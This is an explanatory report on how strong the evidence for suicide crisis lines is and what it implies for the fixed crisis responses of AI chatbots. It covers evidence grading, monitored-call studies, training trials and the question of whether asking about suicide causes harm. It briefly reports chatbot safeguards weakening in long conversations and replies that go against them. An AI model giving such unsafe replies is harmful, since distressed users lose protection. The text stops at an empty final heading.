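# Crisis-line evidence and the fixed crisis responses of AI chatbots

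## Crisis lines, chatbot crisis policies and the quality of the evidence

A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service where trained staff and volunteers talk with people in acute distress. Many countries treat crisis lines as a standard part of suicide prevention. In the United States, people have been able to call the national network of crisis centers, the Lifeline, by dialing 988 since 2022. People now also tell general-purpose AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that they are thinking of suicide, and developers have mostly prepared for this by borrowing from crisis lines. The chatbot gives a hotline number, urges the person to seek help or, in some products, alerts someone else. These responses are fixed, meaning that the developer chooses them before the conversation and ties them to a trigger.

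Whether it makes sense for chatbots to borrow from crisis lines depends on how closely a chatbot conversation resembles a crisis line contact and how good the evidence for crisis lines is. The resemblance is partial, and the evidence is weaker than most people would expect from the reputation of crisis lines.

### A crisis line contact and a chatbot conversation

A person in distress starts the contact with a crisis line. The counselor, meaning any volunteer or professional who answers, addresses the immediate crisis and tries to reduce the person's distress and risk of suicide before the contact ends. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes some further tasks: suggesting strategies, pointing the person toward treatment and, where danger looks immediate, helping local first responders check on them. According to *Low-threshold secondary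 and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026), the service is usually free, anonymous and open day and night. The same paper reports that counselors typically involve emergency services only when someone faces imminent or ongoing harm and the counselor and the person in distress cannot agree on a less invasive safety plan. A safety plan is a short written list of warning signs, coping steps and people to contact.

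A chatbot conversation has no trained person at the other end and no agreed end point. A counselor can use the last minutes of a call to ask how the person feels now and what they will do tonight. A chatbot user may close the app in the middle of an exchange, return two days later, or carry on for hundreds of messages. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against those safeguards.

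The other large difference between crisis lines and chatbots is who uses them. Nearly everyone who contacts a crisis line wants help with a crisis, their own or someone else's, so the line rarely has to work out who is there for that reason. People use ChatGPT for homework, code, recipes and many other things, so software has to pick out the few who are in danger.

Those few are still a great many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimated that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. On a looser definition, which takes in implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, the share of messages was 0.05%. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* worked out the head count: with more than 800 million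 weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. For a rough sense of proportion, the US Veterans Crisis Line took 171,000 calls between July 2007 and September 2010, by the count that Hoffberg and colleagues report. (Calls and users are different units, and the veterans' line serves a narrow population, so the comparison only conveys an order of magnitude.)

By December 2026 the user base had grown to more than 1.2 billion a week, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cited Bloomberg. If the share were still 0.15%, that would be about 1.8 million people, but there is no strong reason to assume it is. OpenAI called the 0.15% figure an initial analysis and warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed. The figure is also based on what people typed, and no clinician assessed them, so it must include some people who were in no immediate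 danger and omits anyone who was in danger but never wrote about it.

### The parts of a chatbot crisis policy

A chatbot's crisis policy has four steps: detection, the model's reply, the referral it shows, and escalation.

Every later step depends on detection, which is hard mainly because suicidal planning or intent is rare among users. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users who show signs of it and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 800 million weekly users, it would correctly flag about 1.08 million people and miss 120,000. It would also wrongly flag about 8 million, so only about one flag in eight would be right. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes the same pattern when it says that catching a useful fraction of cases means tolerating false positives. These false positives limit how forceful a fixed response can be. Showing a hotline number to seven people who did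 not need it would annoy them a little, while sending police to them would do serious harm.

Developers also have to decide how much text a detection system examines. A question that seems ordinary on its own can mean something else after an earlier message about despair. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier safety-relevant context. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats for a limited time. The company reports that its updates improved the rate of safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests that spanned several conversations. It built those tests from deliberately hard cases, so the results show the direction of change but not how often the system fails to detect risk in real users.

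OpenAI trains its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them toward help. When OpenAI asked clinicians to score model responses on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide as desirable or undesirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A developer who fixes the wording in advance is therefore deciding something on which qualified people disagree in roughly a quarter of cases.

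A referral points the person to another source of help. As of August 2025, ChatGPT referred people to 988 in the United States, to the Samaritans in Britain and to an online directory of helplines elsewhere. A referral takes little effort to provide, and anyone can check whether the number appeared, but the transcript will rarely show whether the person called.

Escalation means bringing in someone outside the conversation, such as a human reviewer, a relative or the emergency services. Developers' rules differ most on escalation and keep changing. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sent suspected plans to harm others to human reviewers, who could report them to the police, but that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

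The word "fixed" covers three different mechanisms, and they break in different ways.

- **Inserted text** comes from the interface. When a detector fires, the app itself displays a box with, say, a hotline number, whatever the model has written. The wording is identical every time and a developer can test it like any other software feature. It is also blind to the conversation: someone who has just explained that they called the hotline and hung up will see the hotline's number again.
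- **A trained rule** is a habit that the developer instills in the model with examples and feedback. ChatGPT's hotline referral worked this way in August 2025; OpenAI wrote that the logic was "built into model behavior". The model can fit the referral to what the person has said, but the rule is only a strong tendency. Wording varies from one reply to the next, and the decay in long conversations is a weakness of this mechanism in particular.
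- **An outside procedure** runs beyond the exchange of messages. Examples are an automatic switch to a different model, a queue for human review, or a notice to a parent. The user may see nothing at all, and neither may anyone who reads the transcript, so failures can go unnoticed. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts.

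Crisis line research does not apply directly to chatbots' fixed crisis responses, because nearly all of it studies a whole conversation with a counselor. A fixed response copies one piece of that conversation, perhaps the phone number or the call to emergency services, and leaves out the counselor who would normally decide when to use it. Even excellent evidence that crisis lines work would leave the value of that piece on its own uncertain.

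### How researchers grade the evidence

Evidence grades depend mostly on study design. On the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine scale, as Hoffberg and colleagues apply it, randomized controlled trials are level 1. These trials assign treatments by chance, so the groups should be alike in everything else. Retrospective cohort studies, which use past records to compare people who did and did not use a service, are level 3. Surveys taken at a single point in time and before-after studies of one group are level 4.

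Most crisis line research is at level 4, typically comparing ratings of distress at the start and end of a call. King and colleagues had two raters assess 100 taped calls to Australia's Kids Helpline. Suicidal thoughts eased and callers' mental state improved during the calls, though 14% of callers were still suicidal at the end. But people tend to call when they feel at their worst, and those feelings usually ease somewhat with time. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement the counselor caused.

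An example from a neighboring field shows how misleading before-after studies can be. Spahn and colleagues describe a trial by Frey and colleagues of a website for men with depression or suicidal thoughts. All participants received screening and information about support services, and a randomly chosen group was also sent to the website. Suicidal thoughts declined in both groups, with no significant difference between them. A before-after study of the website group alone would have made the website look effective.

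A badly run trial can be weaker evidence than a careful cohort study, so Hoffberg and colleagues scored each study's risk of bias as well as its design. They considered, among other things, whether the participants resembled the people who use the service, whether raters knew what the researchers hoped to find, and how many people dropped out. A study can do well on one score and badly on the other. One of the two trials in their review, by Mishara and colleagues, has the top design grade but a high risk of bias, with low completion rates and errors in its results table. The only study in the review rated at low risk of bias was a cohort study.

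Few ethics boards would allow the obvious remedy, a trial that connects some callers to a counselor and turns others away. In an Australian review, *Non-clinical interventions and services for individuals with suicide distress or crisis*, Petrunoff, Jackson and colleagues (2025) note that trials are feasible in community settings but that researchers often cannot justify withholding help that may well work. None of the 15 studies they found was a true randomized trial. Eight were at the lowest level of the Australian scale for grading evidence, which is similar to Oxford's.

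Crisis lines are also hard to evaluate for practical reasons. Most promise anonymity, and *Outcomes Used for the Evaluation of Mental Health Helplines* (2024), a conference abstract reviewing 18 studies, reports that this made long-term follow-up difficult in most cases. It also found no consensus on which outcomes should count as success.

A trial measuring suicide deaths would also need to be very large, because suicide is rare even among people who use helplines. Chan and colleagues found a rate of 86.3 per 100,000 among older men in Hong Kong who had used one. If that is the yearly rate, a trial to detect a one-quarter reduction, with the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, would need to follow roughly 250,000 callers in each group for a year. No crisis line study comes near that size with that kind of follow-up, which is a large part of why researchers measure distress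 instead.

Researchers can avoid the ethical problem by comparing one form of help with another, so that nobody goes without. Both trials in the 2020 review did this. One compared calls with counselors who had and had not yet received a particular training course, and the other compared four programs for relatives and friends of suicidal men. Neither compared a crisis line with no crisis line, so neither can show whether crisis lines save lives.

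### What the 2020 and 2026 reviews found

Hoffberg and colleagues screened 757 studies published between January 1990 and May 2018 and kept 33 papers. They judged 80% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. About half measured only short-term outcomes, such as distress at the end of the call. The rest tracked people for between one week and four years, but often lost most of them to follow-up. One Canadian study had one-week results for 8.7% of its original callers. Three papers covered crisis chat and none covered text messaging.

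The most awkward gap for a chatbot developer is that many studies excluded the callers at highest risk, generally those whom counselors judged to be at imminent risk, meaning likely to attempt suicide very soon unless someone acted. This is understandable, since a questionnaire would interrupt an urgent call. But fixed responses matter most for these people, and the more drastic responses, such as contacting emergency services, exist only for them. Results from callers in milder distress may not apply to them.

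The review nonetheless concluded that the evidence supports continuing and expanding crisis lines "as an important safety net". That is a reasonable policy judgment, since callers mostly seem to be better off at the end of the conversation than at the start, and shutting the lines to await better studies would be reckless. But it goes beyond what the studies show about suicide itself.

The scoping review by Spahn and colleagues, published in September 2026, updates the evidence for adults. A scoping review maps the existing research and need not grade it. The review found 24 studies published since 2005, nine on voice calls and seven on text-based help. The voice studies, which now include national lines in Taiwan and Lebanon, all suggest that callers are less distressed after a call. The evidence on text-based help has changed more. The 2020 review had found no study of text messaging, but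 there are now several from Canada, along with a survey of 13,130 users of the Lifeline's chat service, in which 45% of the suicidal users reported feeling less suicidal by the end. These studies are probably the closest available human comparison for chatbots, since chatbot users also type. The one clear exception to the positive results was a moderated forum where suicidal people wrote to each other without a counselor. Afterwards, 35% felt better, 12% felt worse and the rest reported no change.

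Spahn and colleagues call the evidence for voice- and text-based crisis help "robust", which is somewhat too strong. They did not formally assess the quality of the studies, and they acknowledge that most were observational, that most measured only short-term effects, and that evidence on longer-term effects is lacking. They also sometimes summarize individual studies generously. For example, they count a Dutch evaluation of 526 crisis chats as showing positive effects, but the results given in the 2020 review look mixed. Raters judged that 20.2% of users felt better and that 33.1% did not seem to, and the measure of suicidality was missing for nearly two thirds of the chats. The two reviews also differ in the number of trials they report, because Spahn and colleagues class the study of relatives and friends as quasi-experimental. The 2026 review therefore extends the evidence to more countries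 and to text, but the study designs are not much stronger.

The four studies that the review labels as randomized trials tested web pages, self-help modules and pre-written messages, and none of the tested components involved a counselor. Such trials are far easier to run because people can be randomly assigned different texts without anyone being denied help. They also test something closer to a chatbot's inserted text than any phone study does. In these trials, an unguided self-help program reduced suicidal thoughts slightly, and an article by someone who had lived through a crisis had a small benefit that lasted a week, but the website for men added no measurable benefit.

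### Weak evidence of benefit and evidence of no benefit

The evidence on crisis lines consists of many weak studies that mostly point in the same direction. They are compatible with a substantial benefit, a small one, or in some groups none, so they do not show that crisis lines don't work. Showing that would take a large, well-run comparison that found an effect close to zero, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Nobody has run such a comparison for crisis lines as a whole.

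In the Hong Kong study, Chan and colleagues found that older people who had used the helpline died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of the general older population. This does not show that the helpline raised their risk, because people seek out a helpline when they are already struggling. Hoffberg and colleagues read the result as confirmation that callers are a high-risk group who need follow-up care, and warn against treating it as a sign of failure. To learn whether the helpline raised or lowered the risk, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without it.

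Thin evidence is a poor reason for a developer to remove a hotline number, which is easy to show and may help some people. But a developer also can't assume that a response is safe because crisis lines use something like it, because studies too weak to establish a benefit are usually too weak to rule out a harm, particularly when they left out the people at highest risk. The more a fixed response could harm the person who receives it, the less a developer can rely on crisis-line evidence to justify it.

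## Counselor behavior on monitored hotline calls

A fixed response copies one piece of what a counselor does, so a developer needs to know which pieces help. Most of the evidence comes from silent monitoring, in which researchers listen to live calls unheard and rate the counselor and the caller on a set scale. This method is good at describing what happens on calls that go well or badly, but much worse at explaining why they go that way. Researchers need controlled comparisons to explain that, and they have run very few.

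### How researchers rate a live call

RAND, an American research institute, used the method to evaluate crisis centers in California. Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues published the form in *RAND’s Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*. The listener skips some calls, such as those from minors or people who ask not to be monitored. On the rest, the listener ticks off the problems that come up and records whether the counselor asked about suicidal thoughts and past attempts or the caller volunteered the information. The listener scores the counselor from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot") on twelve items, including respect, empathy and preaching. The caller's distress at the start and end of the call is scored on a similar scale. If a caller seems to be at imminent risk when the call ends, the listener can alert a supervisor.

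Callers don't have to answer a questionnaire during the call, so the method can include people in acute danger, whom many other crisis-line studies leave out. But a listener who doesn't know the caller has to judge the caller's feelings from their voice.

Listeners can more easily agree on whether a counselor asked a question than on whether the counselor was respectful. When two RAND listeners scored the same 18 calls, they agreed 94% of the time about past suicide attempts, 89% about past suicidal thoughts and 80% about current ones. For the counselor's manner, Jaycox and colleagues used a statistic that runs from about 0, where the raters' scores have nothing in common, to 1, where they match. It was 0.56 for empathy, 0.37 for respect and 0.00 for letting callers talk about their feelings. The zero probably overstates the disagreement, since the statistic can fall sharply when nearly every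 counselor gets the same score. Ratings of the caller's distress matched well, at 0.92 for the start of the call and 0.79 for the end. The sample was very small, and RAND revised its instructions afterward.

### The 2007 study of 14 crisis centers

Brian Mishara, a psychologist at the University of Quebec at Montreal, and his colleagues published the best-known study using silent monitoring in two papers in 2007. Observers listened to 2,611 calls made to 14 American crisis centers through 1-800-SUICIDE. The team analyzed outcomes for 1,431 crisis calls. The others were requests for information, too short, or impossible to evaluate for some other reason.

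The observers rated empathy and respect directly. For other behaviors the team used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups behaviors which tend to occur on the same calls, and so obtained broader scales:

- **Supportive approach and good contact.** According to the Lifeline Research Foundation's *Summary of Research and Evaluation of Crisis Helplines* (2013), from the research arm of an Australian service unconnected with the American Lifeline, this covered validating the caller's feelings, moral support, suggesting another way to see the problem, talking about one's own experiences and offering to call back.
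- **Collaborative problem-solving.** The counselor collects information about the caller and the problem in order to suggest possible plans.
- **Active listening.** The counselor uses empathy and reflection, meaning that they restate what the caller has said or seems to feel, so that the caller can find their own resources and make their own plan.

The last two definitions follow *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises* (Cox, Wojcik and colleagues, 2021), a study of online chats that took them from the Mishara papers. Empathy and respect were closer to overall impressions. RAND's later form gives a remark such as "it must be hard for you" as an example of empathy and does not define respect.

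Empathy, respect, the supportive approach and collaborative problem-solving were all associated with better outcomes by the end of the call, and the supportive approach had the strongest link. Callers cried more when counselors used active listening, but they were not significantly better off at the end.

Listening may still be useful. The scales separate behaviors that overlap in practice. Cox and colleagues, for instance, counted reassurance as active listening, whereas the 2007 study counted moral support as part of the supportive approach, so nearly the same sentence could be classified as either. In *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, an earlier study of 617 calls at two centers, Mishara and Daigle found that nondirective responses, which are close to active listening, went with larger drops in depression. The 2007 observers thought that a blend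 of listening and direction suited to the call gave the best results. *SMS counselling at a child helpline*, an analysis of 448 text-message sessions at a Danish helpline, similarly found that children benefited more when counselors kept the focus on the child and gave a moderate amount of attention to the problem.

### What counselors left out

The study became known mostly for the counselors' failures. Observers judged that counselors established good initial rapport on 81% of calls, but that 15.5% of calls fell below minimum standards for assessing suicide risk and providing counseling. In 723 of the 1,431 calls, the counselor never asked whether the caller was suicidal, according to a Boston Globe article that accompanies Grohol's *A Study of Suicide Hotlines* (2007). Jaycox and colleagues note that when callers did report suicidal thoughts, counselors failed to ask 46% of them about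 a plan.

The Globe counted 76 calls in which the counselor shouted or was rude, 72 in which the caller waited on hold until hanging up, and four in which the counselor made a remark endorsing suicide. The first two groups together made up about a tenth of the total, assuming little overlap. Another 33 calls involved a suicide attempt in progress.

The center directors mostly described their approach as either active listening or problem-solving, but the observers found no relation between a director's stated approach and what counselors did on the phone. A crisis service's written policy may therefore be a poor guide to its practice, whether the service is a hotline or a chatbot. The finding also helps explain why Mishara wanted monitoring to become standard on crisis lines.

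Mishara, Daigle and colleagues reanalyzed the same 1,431 calls in *Comparison of the effects of telephone suicide prevention help by volunteers* and found that all-volunteer centers assessed risk more often and showed more empathy and respect than centers with paid professionals. They made the comparison after the fact, and the centers may have differed in other ways, including in who called them.

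### How many callers improved

The observers saw no significant change on many measures between the start and end of the call. Where callers did change, they mostly improved. A majority seemed less confused and more decided, and many seemed more hopeful and confident. About one in ten got worse, for example by becoming sadder or more apprehensive.

*Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved by Training* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022) gives more exact figures for suicidal urgency, taken from the later paper by Mishara's group, which also draws on calls in Quebec. Urgency fell in 16% of callers, stayed the same in 76% and appeared to rise in 8%. Some of the 76% may have had little urgency to begin with, leaving no room for the rating to fall. Even so, a developer who expects a few lines of inserted text to reduce a user's suicidal urgency is expecting more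 than observers saw in most whole conversations.

Observers can also misread a caller, and Gould (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, asked 437 suicidal callers directly. Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007), in *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2*, assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight centers and reached 380 of them again within three weeks. A caller's intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest predictor of whether they were suicidal later. End-of-call ratings therefore seem worth collecting, but a counselor who lowers the rating doesn't necessarily lower the later risk.

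### Did good counseling cause the good calls?

The natural reading of the 2007 results is that supportive, collaborative counselors help callers more, but callers could also affect how counselors behave. A caller who is calm enough to discuss options is easier to collaborate with, and is probably more likely to feel better by the end in any case. A counselor can do little except listen when a caller rejects every suggestion or is too distressed to answer. These differences between callers could produce the whole pattern, including the poor results for active listening, even if the counselor's style made no difference.

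The rating forms make the problem worse. On RAND's form, a counselor loses credit for collaborative problem-solving if the caller does not seem to agree with the plan, so the score partly reflects the caller's cooperation rather than the counselor's skill. The same listener also rates both the counselor and the caller. Someone who has just heard a call end warmly may remember the counselor as more empathetic than they were, which would create a correlation between the ratings even without a real link. Unreliable ratings have the opposite effect, since noise in the empathy scores tends to hide a real link, and nobody can say which error is larger.

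There is direct evidence that callers influence what counselors do. Britton and colleagues analyzed a week of calls to the US Veterans Crisis Line, and Hoffberg and colleagues report that 77% of higher-risk callers received a referral, against 49% of the others. Counselors were responding to risk, as they should, so a simple comparison of callers with and without a referral would compare people who were in different amounts of danger when they called.

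Comparing whole centers doesn't solve this either. In RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California*, the share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% at one center to 57% at another, so a center with gentle counselors may have good outcomes just because its calls are easier.

In the chat study by Cox and colleagues, it is still hard to tell whether counselors were influencing clients or responding to them, even though the record is far more detailed. The researchers coded every counselor message in 269 chats with suicidal adults. In the 202 chats they classed as resolved, counselors began with about 88% active listening and moved steadily toward problem-solving. In the 67 unresolved chats, counselors began in nearly the same way, but the shift slowed in the middle and then partly reversed. Cox and colleagues suggest that these counselors may have moved to solutions too soon, noticed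 the strain and gone back to listening. They also say that clients "are surely influencing" the course of the chat.

The definition of the outcome makes it hard to rule out the client's influence. A client who did not accept a referral could make a chat count as unresolved, and that refusal would also stop a counselor from going further with problem-solving. The overall difference in style was also small, with counselors using 63% active listening in resolved chats and 67% in the others. The more useful result is probably that 94% of the variation in style occurred within chats and only 6% between them. Resolved and unresolved chats both contained a great deal of each style, so a chatbot set to only listen or only solve problems would not resemble the counselors in either group.

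One experiment removed the caller's influence by having 40 experienced telephone counselors each take a crisis call from the same client, who was playing a scripted role. The client found counselors most helpful when they talked more, structured the conversation and dealt with practical as well as emotional concerns. This supports the view that style itself matters. But the only judge was an actor who was not in crisis, and the same style may not help a suicidal caller.

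The 2007 correlations are good evidence that calls with supportive counselors tend to go better, but weak evidence that making a counselor more supportive would improve any particular call. They are even weaker evidence that a chatbot would help someone by showing them a sentence copied from such a counselor.

### A trial of suicide intervention training

Researchers have to change counseling to find out what it causes. Gould, Cross and colleagues (2013) did this in *Impact of applied suicide intervention skills training on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* with ASIST, a two-day course that teaches people to intervene with someone who is suicidal. The Lifeline had already decided to introduce the course across its network but could not train every center at once, so the researchers could randomize the order of training.

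Researchers randomly assigned 17 crisis centers to one of three rounds of training. Two staff members from each center took a five-day course for trainers and then taught the two-day version to counselors at their own center. Every center eventually got the training, and those still waiting served as the comparison for those that already had it. This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after study because anything that changed for callers nationwide in 2008 and 2009, when the monitored calls took place, would have affected trained and waiting centers alike. The recession is one example.

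Silent monitors rated 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people. The monitors did not know which center they were listening to or whether the counselor had taken the course, and the counselors did not know when someone was listening. Janssen and colleagues report 764 trained and 646 untrained counselors, but these numbers add up to the 1,410 callers, so they are almost certainly counts of callers.

Callers who reached a trained counselor were more likely to seem less suicidal (odds ratio 1.74), less overwhelmed (1.46) and more hopeful (1.35) by the end of the call. They also seemed less depressed. Jaycox and colleagues summarize the result as significant improvement on four of seven measures of change in the caller.

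An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages. If 40% of callers become less suicidal when they talk to an untrained counselor, the odds of improving are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.74 gives odds of 1.16, which correspond to 1.16 ÷ 2.16, or about 54%. The training would therefore help about 14 more callers in every hundred, so the share who improve would rise by about a third, not by 74%. The gain also depends on the starting point. If only 16% improved without training, the same odds ratio would raise the share to about 25%.

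This would be a worthwhile gain from a two-day course, and the trial is probably the best evidence that a counselor's behavior affects how a suicidal caller feels by the end of a call. However, only 17 centers were available to randomize, the monitors judged callers from their voices, and the results cover only the call itself.

### Why callers did better when counselors had changed so little

In the trial, only six of 23 measures of counselor behavior improved significantly. Trained counselors had longer calls and were more likely to follow up a caller's hints and connect them with thoughts of suicide. They also more often explored the caller's reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying, and discussed friends or relatives who could help. They did not assess suicide risk more fully, and they did no better on empathy or rapport. *ASIST’s Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), a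 summary from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center (SPRC), adds that counselors too often left out risk questions whether or not they had taken the course.

Six of the 23 measures were statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance, so chance is a poor explanation for the results.

LivingWorks (2016), the company that sells ASIST, argues that the six changes make the course distinctive and that the trial has "proven" those features effective. The behaviors that changed were associated with better outcomes for callers, but the researchers randomized only the training, not the behaviors. Whether a caller talks about reasons for living depends partly on the caller, and someone who can name a few may already be coming out of the worst of the crisis. The link between these behaviors and better calls therefore has the same weakness as the correlations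 from 2007, even though it comes from a randomized trial.

Call length is similarly hard to interpret. Longer calls may help because the counselor has time to do more, or because distress eases with time whatever the counselor does. Callers who are starting to feel better may also be more willing to stay on the line.

Another possibility is that the course improved something the monitors could not rate well. If they found empathy as hard to judge as RAND's listeners did, they could easily have missed a modest improvement in it. A later analysis of the same trial gives this some support. Researchers scored videotapes of the trainers and compared the scores with counselors' later behavior on calls. Counselors did better when their trainer had taught skillfully. How closely the trainer had followed the manual mattered much less, and counselors whose trainers followed it more closely even asked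 fewer questions about past attempts. Counselors seem to have picked up skill from their trainers in a way that the written content does not fully explain.

The overlap with earlier training probably explains some of the null results. Gould and colleagues point out that the centers' routine courses already covered much of the same material, particularly risk assessment. In that case the trial provides little evidence about the value of asking about risk, because both groups of counselors asked about it to a similar extent.

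Monitor expectations could also have biased the ratings. The monitors did not know which counselors had taken the ASIST course, but they might have guessed from its recognizable style, especially with a checklist full of ASIST behaviors. A monitor who guessed right and expected the training to work could have heard more relief in the caller's voice. There is no sign that this happened, but ratings from the callers themselves would have been a useful check.

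The trial gives developers reasonable support for the course as a whole, but much less for any single line from it. Having a chatbot ask users about their reasons for living is sensible to try, but the trial did not test it.

### A Dutch training study that found no added benefit

Janssen and colleagues tried to improve outcomes on the crisis chat of 113 Suicide Prevention in the Netherlands, a medium much closer to a chatbot than a phone call is. An earlier evaluation of the service had suggested that training in therapeutic techniques might help. Janssen and colleagues chose motivational interviewing, a counseling style for people with mixed feelings about a decision. The counselor avoids pressure and tries to draw out the person's own arguments for change, which practitioners call "change talk". This is somewhat similar to ASIST's attention to reasons for living and mixed feelings about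 dying.

The study had a comparison group but no random assignment. The researchers first collected ratings from people who chatted with counselors using the service's standard method, in which counselors build rapport, clarify the story, work on a goal and then close the conversation. They then gave the same counselors about seven hours of workshops, with optional coaching afterward, and collected ratings again. In all, 756 users and 55 counselors took part. Users rated nine risk factors, such as feeling trapped and the urge to kill themselves, on a seven-point scale before and after the chat.

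Users improved on all nine measures, and the training made no significant difference to any of them. Users' ratings of their urge to kill themselves fell by about 1.5 points during a chat with the standard method. The difference between the two methods was 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 points in favor of the new method to 0.30 against it. At best, the training added about 15% to the improvement seen with the standard method. Few other results in crisis-line research come as close to evidence of no benefit, because this interval is narrow enough to rule out a large gain.

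This result, however, applies only to this short course and to the people who answered. More than 14,000 people visited the helpline during the study, but most either talked to a counselor outside the study or did not complete the second questionnaire. Those who completed it may have been more satisfied than the others. The two sets of chats also took place in different seasons. These problems affect the size of the improvement more than the comparison between methods, since a similar selection presumably applied to both.

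Detailed coding of the chats showed that the counselors had learned motivational interviewing. About 93% of their responses fitted the technique, against a benchmark of 75%. But the users did not respond as the theory predicts. Only about 40% of their relevant statements were change talk (the paper's discussion gives 48%), against a benchmark of 78%. Janssen and colleagues suspect that the training was too short or that a chat leaves too little time. They also allow that a single conversation with someone so distressed may not achieve more.

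Someone who checked only the counselors' side of the transcripts would have called the training a success. A developer who checks only whether a model follows its crisis rules could make the same mistake.

Several differences could explain why ASIST appeared to work when this course did not. ASIST took two full days, while this course took seven hours. The ASIST trial relied on observers, while the Dutch study asked the users. The centers, callers and standard training also differed. Two studies are too few to separate these explanations, but together they make it hard to argue that every well-regarded counseling method will improve crisis conversations once people have learned to follow it.

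### Which behaviors could become rules

A developer can write a rule for a behavior when two strangers reading the transcript would agree on whether it happened. RAND's small reliability test roughly suggests that questions and referrals meet this standard, while respect and rapport do not. Several behaviors associated with better calls meet it only in part, because a developer can fix the words in advance but the right timing depends on the person.

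| Behavior | Evidence from monitored calls and chats | Can a developer write it as a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly about suicide | Counselors left it out of half the calls in 2007; ASIST did not lead to fuller risk assessment | Yes |
| Asking who among friends or family could help | More common after ASIST, and went with better outcomes | Yes |
| Exploring reasons for living | More common after ASIST, and went with better outcomes | The question, yes; when to ask it, no |
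| Offering options and asking for the person's view | Went with better calls in 2007 | Partly; the options have to fit the person |
| Moving from listening to problem-solving | Steadier in the chats that Cox and colleagues classed as resolved | Only as a general order |
| Empathy and respect | Went with better calls in 2007; ASIST did not visibly increase empathy | No |
| Talking about one's own experiences | Part of the supportive approach in 2007 | No; a chatbot has no such experiences to share honestly |

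The case for a rule is strongest where human counselors most often fall short. A counselor at the end of a long shift may avoid an awkward question, and California crisis centers varied widely in how often their counselors asked the recommended risk questions. A model should be able to ask more consistently, at least early in a conversation. The monitoring studies do not show that asking makes people feel better, so the rule has to be justified as a way to assess how much danger the person is in.

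Rules can also forbid harmful responses. A chatbot will not leave anyone on hold, but it could make a remark like the four that endorsed suicide, and a developer doesn't need a trial to justify banning such remarks. Catching them all is harder, because if they occurred at a rate of four in 1,431, a test of a few hundred conversations could easily contain none.

Empathy is the hardest case because it looks easy to script. A developer could have a model tell every distressed user that things must be hard for them, and RAND's form would allow a listener to count the sentence as empathy. By the third time, the user would probably think nobody was listening. In 2007, better calls were associated with an observer's impression of how the counselor had treated the caller over the whole conversation. A developer can use examples to train a model to show empathy and respect throughout a conversation,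 then ask people to judge complete conversations. Trained listeners agree only moderately about these qualities, so each conversation needs several judges, and at least some of the judgments should come from the users themselves.

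## Asking about suicide, safety planning and follow-up contact

Asking directly about suicide is probably the easiest counselor behavior to turn into a rule, but monitored calls show little about how the question affects the person who hears it. Researchers have tested this more rigorously in schools and clinics, and they have tested safety planning and follow-up contact more rigorously in hospital emergency departments than on hotlines. However, nearly all of the research on planning and follow-up involves a human helper.

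### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

*Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005) tested the common fear that asking about suicide might plant the idea. The participants were 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. Gould and colleagues randomly assigned whole classes to one of two mental health surveys, only one of which asked about suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Two days later, both groups took a second survey that included these questions.

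Of the students who had answered the suicide questions in the first survey, 4.7% reported suicidal thoughts since then, compared with 3.9% of the others. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Distress was about the same in both groups right after the first survey and two days later. However, a small harm is still possible. A rough calculation that ignores the grouping into classes gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 percentage points fewer students with suicidal thoughts to 2.4 points more, and an interval that accounted for the grouping would be somewhat wider. The study did not measure effects beyond two days.

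Students who were already struggling did no worse when asked about suicide. Psychiatric News reported that among the 544 students with raised depressive symptoms, 18.9% of those asked and 23.8% of those not asked had suicidal thoughts afterward. That difference could also be due to chance, but depressed students who had been asked were significantly less distressed than those who had not, and students with a past attempt were significantly less suicidal if they had been asked. Gould suggested that the question may have come as a relief. This is plausible, but subgroup results from a study designed to look for harm are weak evidence of a benefit.

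Later research has found similar results. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues (2022), in *What's the harm in asking?*, pooled eight studies that compared people who were and were not asked, and found no significant effect on suicidal behavior, self-injury or distress. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, a meta-analysis of 13 articles, also found no significant harm. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, a randomized trial among London primary care patients with signs of depression, found that screening did not seem to make people feel that life was not worth living. Polihronis and colleagues say that more trials with a low risk of bias are needed to settle the question.

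### Does asking help?

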